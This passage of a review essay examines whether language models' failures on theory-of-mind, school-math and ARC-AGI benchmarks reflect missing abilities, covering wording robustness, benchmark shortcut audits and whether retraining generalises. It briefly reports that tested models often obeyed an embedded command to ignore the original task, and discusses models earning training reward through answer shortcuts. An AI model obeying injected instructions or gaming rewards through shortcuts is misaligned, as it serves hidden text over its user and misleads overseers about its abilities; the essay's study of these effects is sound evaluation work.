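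The strict score increases the effect of such errors, since one faulty key is enough to fail a model on the whole set. If one question in a hundred had a faulty key and each set had five questions, about 5% of the sets would contain a faulty key. People would also lose points on these sets if they noticed the problem, so faulty keys don't necessarily explain the gap between people and models. Measuring how much they contribute would require comparing people and models on the same sets.

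### Changes that leave the answer the same

Some failures have nothing to do with social reasoning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made harmless changes to the questions in eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They added typos and extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the question, inserted unnecessary context or paraphrased the text. A language model and human experts checked a sample of the changed questions and found that 99.8% still had all the information needed to answer them.

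For each type of change, the table shows how many percentage points a model lost under the worst version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Symbols or blank lines around the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
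| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The abstract's figure of about 21% matches the largest number in the table, which is for a small model. Most of the larger models lost fewer than ten points. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, but in a separate experiment, step-by-step reasoning only reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

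Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let q be the share of wordings in which the model answers a given question correctly. The total variance in right and wrong answers is then

Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when the model's answer to the same question changes with the wording. For example, two models could each get half of all answers right. If one gets the same half of the questions right in every wording, all its variance is in the first term. If the other gets every question right in half of the wordings, all its variance is in the second.

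The second term accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each wording only once, so they may include changes in the answers that happened by chance. Wording can also account for a large share of the variance while causing few wrong answers. If a model answered every question correctly in 99 of 100 wordings, all of its variance would come from wording, but only 1% of its answers would be wrong.

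Wording can easily explain a wrong answer to one altered story, but it is a much less likely explanation when a model fails a whole category. GPT-4's score on the transfer stories fell from 97.5% to zero when the containers were transparent. None of the average drops in *Brittlebench* is close to that large.

Ullman's changes also differ from typos and paraphrases because most of them change the correct answer. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested both kinds of change. She started with 100 school mathematics problems and used a language model to generate variants at five levels of severity. Of these variants, 4,473 passed automatic checks. Six types of change left the answer the same, and a seventh made the problem impossible to answer, so the model being tested should refuse or point out what was wrong.

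A model "collapsed" at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under paraphrase, typos, format changes, irrelevant sentences or extra length. GPT-4o-mini collapsed under irrelevant sentences and extra length, and Phi-4-mini, a small model, collapsed under typos.

All four models did far worse when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore the original task. This illustrates the difference between competence and performance. A model that obeys such a command may be able to solve the problem, though a user could still reasonably complain that it didn't.

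The problems without an answer produced the sharpest contrast. The models objected to 92% to 95% of problems that lacked essential information. But when a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated a number instead. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at the original mathematics, objected 47% of the time. Golsefid had asked all the models for a final number, which may have discouraged them from objecting, but that doesn't explain why they objected far more often when information was missing.

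The stronger models handled a familiar problem in unfamiliar words, but they often failed to detect when a familiar-looking problem no longer made sense. A model that applies the usual Sally-Anne plot to transparent containers may be making a similar mistake. The comparison is only suggestive, because Golsefid tested older or smaller models on arithmetic, and GPT-4o-mini graded the replies to the unanswerable problems.

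### A matched test of the transparent bag

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can infer what people believe from what they can see. They could write pairs of stories that differ only in whether a container is opaque or transparent. For each story, they would ask what the character believes is inside and what a photograph taken from where she is standing would show. The photograph question requires the same knowledge about transparent plastic but doesn't require any reasoning about a mind.

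They could then repeat every story in several wordings, leave out words like "yet", and ask for both multiple-choice and written answers. People would answer the same questions. The results for the transparent containers would help to separate the explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| People disagree about what the character believes | The story is ambiguous or the key is wrong |
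| The model gets the photograph wrong as well | It doesn't understand what is visible |
| The model's answer changes with the wording | It is sensitive to wording |
| The model chooses the right option but writes a wrong answer | The answer format is the problem |
| People are right, and the model gets the photograph right but the belief wrong in every wording and format | It cannot infer this belief from what the character sees |

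The last result would be strong evidence of a missing ability, though a narrower one than theory of mind as a whole. The existing evidence suggests that GPT-4 lacks this ability but doesn't establish it. Pi and colleagues found that replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, so an unfamiliar word probably didn't cause the failure. But they did not ask a question like the one about the photograph, which would have shown whether GPT-4 had trouble with what Sam could see or with what she would conclude from it.

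## Whether retraining on social scenarios gives lasting gains

A developer who finds that a model misjudges what people can see through clear plastic can remove the failures by training it on a few hundred stories about transparent containers. The model may then work out what people see, or it may have learned only what to answer when a story mentions a transparent container. Ullman did not share his generator because he feared that scores would rise for the second reason.

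### Training away

Training away failures means updating a model on the cases it got wrong, so that it gets them right but still solves the task in the same way. In Ullman's example of the machine that has memorised products, an engineer could add 213 × 261 to the list, and then 214 × 261 when a critic tries that. Even a table of 998,001 entries, covering every pair of numbers from 1 to 999, would not let the machine multiply 1,204 by 38.

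A language model generalises at least a little, so each "entry" in its table would cover a family of similar stories, such as all those with see-through bags, and the table would grow one family at a time. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten kinds of change in turn and records its score on each kind before training on it. These first-try scores should rise if the model is learning to track beliefs, but if it is only adding entries, it will do as badly on the tenth kind as it did on the first. Scores taken after all the training may not distinguish the two cases, because the model might score 95% on the ten kinds in either one.

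Most researchers use a simpler check, in which they train once and then test on something they left out of training. Here, a gain is lasting if it holds on new datasets, in new question formats and at higher orders of belief.

### Seven mixtures of training data

Sarangi and Salam (2025) applied this check to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving each attempt 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

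The training questions came from three benchmarks: Hi-ToM's nested beliefs, FANToM's conversations and ExploreToM's generated stories. Three datasets can be combined in seven ways, so the researchers trained seven models, with 900 examples from each dataset. They kept a fourth benchmark, OpenToM, entirely for testing. Its stories, which a language model wrote, are about characters with different tastes who move things around. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models and for the untrained one:

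| Training data | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, answering directly | 60.5 | 20.5 | 40.6 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| None, reasoning before answering | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

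Every model improved greatly on the benchmarks it had trained on. But on OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as the 59.2% the untrained model scored when it reasoned before answering. That is a fairer baseline than the 55.3% it scored without reasoning, because the trained models also reason before answering. The test had about 600 questions, so chance alone could move a score by four points in either direction.

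Some of the rise on FANToM from 20.5% to 91.5% may come from a changed preference between two kinds of answer rather than better social reasoning. These questions had two options, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. The untrained model mostly picked the wrong option, and reversing all its choices would have raised its score to about 80%.

The last column of the table shows scores on a new question format from FANToM, in which the model lists who knows a fact or who could answer a question about it. The model trained only on FANToM scored slightly lower on these lists than the untrained model. A model that had learned to keep track of who knows what should have improved at least somewhat, even though lists are harder to get exactly right.

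One result on OpenToM might be an exception. The model trained on FANToM got 90% of the first-order location questions right, compared with 79% for the untrained model. But the model trained on both FANToM and ExploreToM got only 74%. With seven models and several types of question, one such gain could easily be luck. On second-order location questions, none of the seven models scored above 46%, and the untrained model scored 44%.

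Longer training did not seem to help. Over ten passes through the data, scores on the training benchmarks kept rising, while scores on the others stayed flat or fell.

### Why the deepest questions became the easiest

Results on Hi-ToM are doubtful evidence that retraining gives a lasting gain. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on first-, second- and third-order questions, and its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 34.2% to 94.2%. But the trained model answered only 73.3% of first-order questions correctly, and someone who can work out what Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dave thinks should have no trouble working out what Anne thinks.

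Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. A simple rule gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM's questions, and to 99% of those at third and fourth order. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the first character named in the question left.

In a short Hi-ToM story, Jackson, Charlotte, Avery, Liam and Benjamin are in a cellar, and some corn is in a blue chest. Jackson leaves. Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate and leaves, and then Avery, Liam and Benjamin leave one by one. Where does Jackson think Benjamin thinks the corn is?

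A reader who tracks beliefs notes that Benjamin saw the corn being moved and thinks it is in the crate. Jackson had already left, so he doesn't know about the move and assumes that Benjamin still thinks the corn is in the chest. The shortcut gives the same answer, the chest, using only the first name in the question, Jackson, and where the corn was when he left. With the shortcut, the answer would be the same without Benjamin's name or with two more names after it.

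The rule fails on the reverse question, "Where does Benjamin think Jackson thinks the corn is?" Benjamin left last, when the corn was in the crate, so the rule gives "crate". But Benjamin knows that Jackson left before the move, so the right answer is the chest. If the rule solves 99% of Hi-ToM's deep questions, questions like this one must be rare among them.

A related shortcut gives the right answer both ways round, and it helps to explain why depth could make questions easier. In a story as simple as the one about the corn, the right answer is always where the object was when the first of the *named* characters left. That character missed everything that happened afterwards, and the others know it if they were still there. A fourth-order question names four of the five people. If the names are random and don't repeat, they include the very first person to leave 80% of the time, compared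 with 20% for a first-order question. A model could therefore ignore the names altogether, always say where the object was at the first departure, and be right at least that often:

| Order of belief | Minimum score for "where it was at the first departure" | Score of a model trained only on fourth-order questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | 35.0% |
| Second | 40% | 52.5% |
| Third | 60% | 73.3% |
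| Fourth | 80% | 85.8% |

The last column comes from another experiment by Sarangi and Salam. The resemblance doesn't prove that their model used this shortcut, since some Hi-ToM stories have several scenes, or characters who tell each other where the object is. But before this training, the model had answered 65.8% of the first-order questions correctly. Training on the deepest questions made it much worse at the simplest ones, which is hard to explain if it was learning to reason about beliefs.

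### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

Lu and colleagues had found similar jumps in even smaller models. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 2,000 Hi-ToM questions up to third order and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. The smallest model's score on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data, rose from 24% to 86%. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46% without such training.

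The smaller models also stopped writing out their reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the responses of the model with 1.5 billion weights were 88% shorter on average, while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". We would expect it if the model had found a rule that needs no written steps, though a model could in principle track beliefs without writing anything down.

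The largest models kept writing out who had seen what. To test whether this reasoning was useful, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o-mini along with the fourth-order questions. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the full reasoning, and to 77.3% with the concluding sentence removed. With the 3-billion-weight model's reasoning, it scored 76.2%, or 55.8% without the conclusion. The larger models' reasoning therefore contained useful information beyond the final answer, but it might have been information usable in a shortcut, such as where the object was when a certain character left.

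Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The smallest model reached 88% on fourth-order questions and one of the 7-billion-weight models reached 94%, and results were similar with a quarter of the training data. The researchers conclude that a model may not need explicit, human-like reasoning to do well on these benchmarks. However, the fine-tuned models' scores on a test of school mathematics dropped almost to zero, perhaps because practice in giving bare answers taught them to skip the working that mathematics requires. Reinforcement learning left the mathematics scores roughly unchanged.

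The gains were also smaller when the wording changed. After reinforcement learning, the standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% on ExploreToM's bare lists of actions but 75% on the versions rewritten as natural stories. The rewriting sometimes makes the right answer unclear, so even a perfect reader would score somewhat lower on the stories.

### An audit for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the data caused such results, and devised a two-part audit to find which benchmarks have shortcuts. A dataset fails the audit if it fails either part.

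In one part, a language model looks at a small sample of questions and answers and suggests shortcuts, such as "name the last container mentioned". The researchers write each suggestion as a short program and run it on questions outside the sample. They compare its accuracy A with a baseline A₀, which is the score from guessing at random or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The program counts as a shortcut if

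A − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05). For instance, if each question has four options and the most common answer is right 30% of the time, then A₀ is 30%, and a shortcut must be right at least half of the time to count. The researchers repeat the whole procedure three times.

The other part looks for superficial clues in the answer options, such as their length or how many words they share with the story. For each feature Z, the researchers compute its mutual information with Y, the label that marks an option as right or wrong:

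I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) × log [p(z, y) / (p(z) × p(y))]

They divide this by the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain the label is to begin with. The result is 0 if the feature doesn't help find the right option and 1 if it always identifies that option. A dataset fails if the average over all features is 0.15 or more.

Four of the eight benchmarks they audited failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. Sarangi and Salam had trained on three of these, and Lu and colleagues on two. The shortcuts varied:

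| Benchmark | Shortcut | How often it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploreToM | For "In which room ...?", name the only or most prominent room | 98%, on 58% of the questions |
| ExploreToM | For containers, name the one mentioned last | 72%, on the other 42% |
| FANToM | For "Does X know ...?", say yes if X's name appears in the short version of the conversation | 85% |
| FANToM | For factual questions, reject the option that says the text "does not provide" the information | 100% |
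| ToMi | For where an object "really" is, name the last container | 100% |

The rule of naming the last container correctly answers ToMi's questions about where the object really is. This is a weak criticism of ToMi, because those questions are controls, as in the Sally-Anne task, and the rule's success on them doesn't show that a model can answer the belief questions without tracking beliefs. Still, a model that trains on many of these control questions gets less practice in tracking beliefs.

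The audit can also miss shortcuts. A rule that beats the baseline by 19 points would not count, although a model could still earn reward by using it during training. Averaging over the features can hide a strong clue. If one of five features scores 0.6 and the others score 0, the average is 0.12 and the dataset passes. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of the simple shortcuts, and they accept that some may remain in the datasets that passed.

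### Training on flawed and cleaner data

Zhong and colleagues first trained models on ExploreToM, which had failed the audit, and tested them on Hi-ToM:

| Training on ExploreToM | 3B model: ExploreToM | 3B model: Hi-ToM | 7B model: ExploreToM | 7B model: Hi-ToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
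| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All the trained models scored above 93% on ExploreToM but got worse on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM had failed the audit too, though that matters less for a drop in score than it would for a high score. A model can use a shortcut to answer Hi-ToM's questions correctly without tracking beliefs, but a model that did track beliefs would also answer them correctly.

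The written reasoning also got worse. A language model rated the reasoning's logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 for the untrained model and 1.0 for the model trained on ExploreToM.

The researchers then turned to the four datasets that had passed. These were OpenToM, a set of conversations called ToMATO, and two benchmarks that combine text with video, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. In each case, they trained a 7-billion-weight model on one part of the dataset and tested it on another:

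| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, answer only | Reinforcement learning, written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| MMToM-QA | 45.0 | 74.3 | | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3 | 75.2 | | 81.1 |

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning now gave the best results every time, although on ExploreToM it had given the 7-billion-weight model its worst result. On OpenToM's belief questions, it beat supervised fine-tuning only on the second-order ones. On questions about a character's attitude to what someone else had done, it scored 76%, compared with 65% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored 36% on those questions, the same as before training.

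These are still scores on familiar kinds of data. The tests of lasting gains are in the next table.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| MMToM-QA in an apartment | Five new settings, such as outer space | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
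| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning improved every score. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM made the model worse on ToMATO. Consistent with this, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) remark in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* that fine-tuning on theory-of-mind datasets often harms generalisation.

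Zhong and colleagues also altered stories, much as Ullman had. They used GPT-5 to make a minimal edit that changed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the fine-tuned model fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. On ToMATO, the fine-tuned model fell from 87.9% to 73.8%, and the reinforcement-learning model fell from 90.0% to 85.3%.

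These figures give a minimum for how often each model got both versions of a story right. Out of 100 pairs from OpenToM, the model trained by reinforcement learning gets about 89 originals and 81 altered versions right. If its mistakes overlap as little as possible, it gets both right in 89 + 81 − 100 = 70 pairs, or 79% of the originals it answered correctly. For the fine-tuned model, the minimum is 59%. A model that had only memorised what happens in OpenToM's usual plots would not do so well on stories whose answers had changed.

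### How far the cleaner data explain the difference

Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that Sarangi and Salam found no lasting gain because they trained on data that let the model earn rewards through shortcuts. The data are an obvious possible explanation, since both teams used Qwen2.5-7B and rewarded correct final answers. But Zhong's team also used a different learning algorithm, a learning rate 40 times as high, and 2,800 questions from OpenToM, where Sarangi and Salam used 900 per dataset. Nobody has repeated one team's experiment with the other's data and everything else unchanged.

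The two papers' results on new datasets are also more alike than their conclusions. Sarangi and Salam's best model beat the untrained one by 2.6 points on OpenToM. Zhong's model, trained on OpenToM, beat the untrained one by 2.9 points on ToMATO, about an eighth of the 22.5-point gain from training on ToMATO itself. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is larger, but ExploreToM failed the audit, and a model that started naming the last container slightly more often would also have improved there.

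There is better evidence that gains carry over to higher-order questions. Training on OpenToM's first-order questions raised the score on second-order ones by almost 29 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on both. But the researchers didn't test beyond second order because they knew of no dataset with deeper questions that was free of serious shortcuts. They also didn't change the question format while keeping the same stories, a test that Sarangi and Salam's FANToM model failed.

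OpenToM may have shortcuts of its own. The fine-tuned model lost 17 points when small edits changed the answers, so it was probably relying on some clue that the audit had not found. The drop could also have come from ambiguity in some of the edited stories. When the researchers inspected the mistakes that the model trained by reinforcement learning made on edited stories, they attributed most of them to ambiguity.

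Together, the two studies make it likely that flawed data prevent lasting gains, but they give weaker support for the claim that better data are enough to produce lasting gains. Neither team trained a model with more than about 7 billion weights, and larger models may learn more general rules from the same examples.

### Rewarding if-then rules

Researchers can also change what a model writes before it answers. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) had models write a single if-then rule before each answer. They suspected that models often infer a person's belief correctly but then fail to use it when predicting what the person will do. In one story, a coworker swaps the oat milk in Noor's pitcher for almond milk while she is busy. One rule for this story could be that if Noor thinks the pitcher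 still holds oat milk, she will make the latte from that pitcher.

They trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on BigToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and OpenToM. These are the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 45.5 |
| No training, but the prompt asks for a rule | 52.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 66.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on rules and answers | 61.4 |
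| Reinforcement learning with free reasoning | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with rules | 74.2 |

The rules took about half as many tokens as free reasoning. But the models that wrote rules had also done a short warm-up in which they imitated example rules. Without the warm-up, they beat the models that reasoned freely by only 0.8 points on average. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the warm-up, possibly combined with the if-then format, rather than from the format alone.

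The reward depended on the final answer and on the presence of a rule, but not on whether the rule made sense. The smallest model wrote, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket," and then correctly answered that Noah would look for a sweater in a bucket. Even the example rule that GPT-5-mini had written for the story about the corn was wrong. It implied that Jackson thinks Benjamin believes the corn is where Charlotte put it, although Jackson did not see her move it.

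The researchers gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, as Lu and colleagues had done with free reasoning. Rules from models with up to 1.5 billion weights lowered its scores, while rules from larger models mostly raised them. So larger models seem to write rules that are relevant to the problem.

These results do not show a lasting gain, because Oh and colleagues tested each model on new questions from the same benchmarks it was trained on. Two of the four benchmarks, Hi-ToM and ToMi, had failed an audit by Zhong and colleagues, which covered eight benchmarks but not BigToM. The 14-billion-weight model may have scored 68% on Hi-ToM because it reasoned better about beliefs or because it had partly learned a shortcut.

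### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether cleaner data produce lasting gains by using one program to generate two training sets of the same size and style. Known shortcuts would nearly always give the right answer in the flawed set, as in Hi-ToM, but each would be right no more often than a guess in the balanced set. For example, the balanced set would include the story about the corn with both questions, and in versions where Jackson watches through a window or Charlotte phones him. Leaving out every question that a shortcut answers correctly would not work, because a model could then learn to avoid the shortcut's answer.

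A third set would contain stories of the same length about moving objects, with questions that don't involve anyone's beliefs. Any gain from training on this set would have to come from practice in following events or answering this kind of question.

The researchers would train copies of the same model on each set, with identical settings and several random seeds. They would then test all the copies on stories by writers who had not seen the training data, in several question formats, and with balanced questions up to fourth order. The possible results would mean different things:

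| Result on the new tests | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Only the balanced set helps | Flawed data explain why Sarangi and Salam found no lasting gain |
| No set helps | Models of this size learn narrow rules even from better data |
| The flawed and balanced sets help equally | Known shortcuts in the training data matter less than Zhong and colleagues believe |
| The set without beliefs helps as much as the balanced one | The gain comes from following events, not from reasoning about minds |

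A good result for the balanced set could still depend on a shortcut that nobody had thought of. To guard against this, the researchers could continue the experiment in rounds. In each round, outside critics would write a new kind of story, and the researchers would record the model's first-try score before training it on that kind. They would repeat this with models of several sizes and compare the first-try scores with those of an untrained copy, since some kinds of story may be easier than others. If the trained model's lead grew from round to round, it would be learning something that carried over to new situations. If its lead stayed near zero while it mastered each kind after training, the training would be fixing failures only on the kinds of story it covered.

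## Whether gains last in mathematics, puzzles and Go

An experiment in which critics invent new kinds of story in each round would be slow to run, partly because people disagree about some of the answers. A program can check the answer to a sum, the solution to a grid puzzle or the winner of a game of Go, so researchers can see more clearly how far a model's gains extend in these domains.

### School mathematics with changed details

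GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the test, then ran 25 models on every version.

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered the models' scores more than changing the names did. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best version of the problems than on its worst. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical new version. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems were in the training data.

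Both results are weaker evidence than they look. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, but a pupil who knows the method and slips at random on one question in five would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The score on the originals also comes from only 100 questions, so chance alone could move a score of 90% by about six points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated that score as exact in their significance test. They concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions their critics prefer.

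An irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
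| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The "up to 65%" in the abstract is the figure for Phi-3-mini, a small model. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

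Some of the clauses are less obviously irrelevant than the one about small kiwis, so even school mathematics has some doubtful answer keys. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but the "if" suggests that it matters, much as "yet" may have made the popcorn label seem important.

The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one additional relevant clause, using templates that were not in the test. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two additional clauses. The researchers infer that more training data will not improve the reasoning of language models, which is a very broad conclusion to draw from one small model.

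### Newer models on changed problems

Irrelevant details still mislead some later models. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use the numbers in an irrelevant sentence. But Golsefid started from the same 100 problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues, and of the four models she tested, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when she added irrelevant sentences.

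Her threshold for a collapse, 80% of the original score, was fairly lenient. On problems with an irrelevant clause, o1-preview scored 77.4, which is 83% of its 92.7 on the problems with new names and numbers. A similar drop in her study would not have counted as a collapse, so the other three models she tested may still have a milder form of the weakness.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) took harder problems from a US competition for secondary-school pupils and changed them in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%. Open models' scores also fell a great deal, mostly when the text was distorted or encoded visually, and some scored zero on such problems. All the models did relatively well when only the meaning of some words changed. Reading scrambled text is an auxiliary demand, so these losses don't necessarily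 show a weakness in mathematics.

Better calculation doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model coped less well with new names and numbers when it wrote a program to solve each problem than when it reasoned in words. A program can prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't help if the model has misread the problem.

The drops in 2024 therefore did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. It is harder to know why newer models do better, because the templates have been public since 2024 and developers could have trained on problems like them.

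### Models trained on two operations

Researchers can know which problems are new to a model only if they control everything it learns. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on an artificial task that mostly uses two operations on strings of letters. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and "move" shifts the first letter to the end. Replacing turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving then turns NCCYR into CCYRN. The model writes out the intermediate string before giving its answer, which is a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning.

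Each problem in the main experiment applies two operations in a row:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps and answer both correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same pair as in the test | | 100% |
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 0.01% |
| Replace–replace | Replace–move | 0% |
| Replace–replace | Move–move | 0% |

The last two rows are weak evidence of poor reasoning. A model trained only on "replace" has no information about what "move" does, and neither would a person with the same training. The second row is a fairer test because the model was trained on both operations. It wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost always got the final answer wrong, apparently because it was following a similar pair from its training.

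Conversely, a model trained on replace–move got every intermediate step wrong on move–replace but every final answer right, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. A reward or benchmark based only on final answers would have given this model full marks.

Zhao and colleagues repaired a failure by fine-tuning the model on data that included the missing pair. About 15 examples in every 100,000 were generally enough for the model to learn the pair quickly. Those examples cover only a tiny share of the possible strings, so the model must have learned something general about the pair. It had not learned this from the other pairs, so this looks like training away failures one family at a time.

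Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four.

The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and results from models this small may not apply to larger ones. Zhao and colleagues answer that size made little difference in this range, and that two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, behaved similarly when fine-tuned on the task. This is a reasonable reply about size, but it doesn't address the variety of the training data. A commercial model is trained on an enormous number of operations and could learn from them how to combine operations in general, which a model trained on three pairs has little chance to do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data, because developers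 don't disclose those data.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to be new to anyone who tries them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The official scores come from puzzles that developers cannot see. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the best score reached 84.6% in February 2026.

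The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, doubts that this rise came only from better reasoning. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful attempts and repeat the process millions of times. The secret puzzles then resemble ones the model has trained on. The Foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, but not how much that training raised its score.

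A specialised system can also do fairly well without broad ability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a network with only 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers made the secret games deliberately different from the 25 public ones. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

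(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the testers stop a model at about five times the human number, when the level is worth only about 4%. A total score of 0.50% therefore doesn't mean that a model won one game in 200, and it isn't comparable with 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

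Scores on the new games depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves. With a harness that researchers designed by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0% on both.

The table compares results from ARC Prize's own harness with results from harnesses that use the model developer's settings. The launch figure comes from the Foundation's paper. The other figures come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

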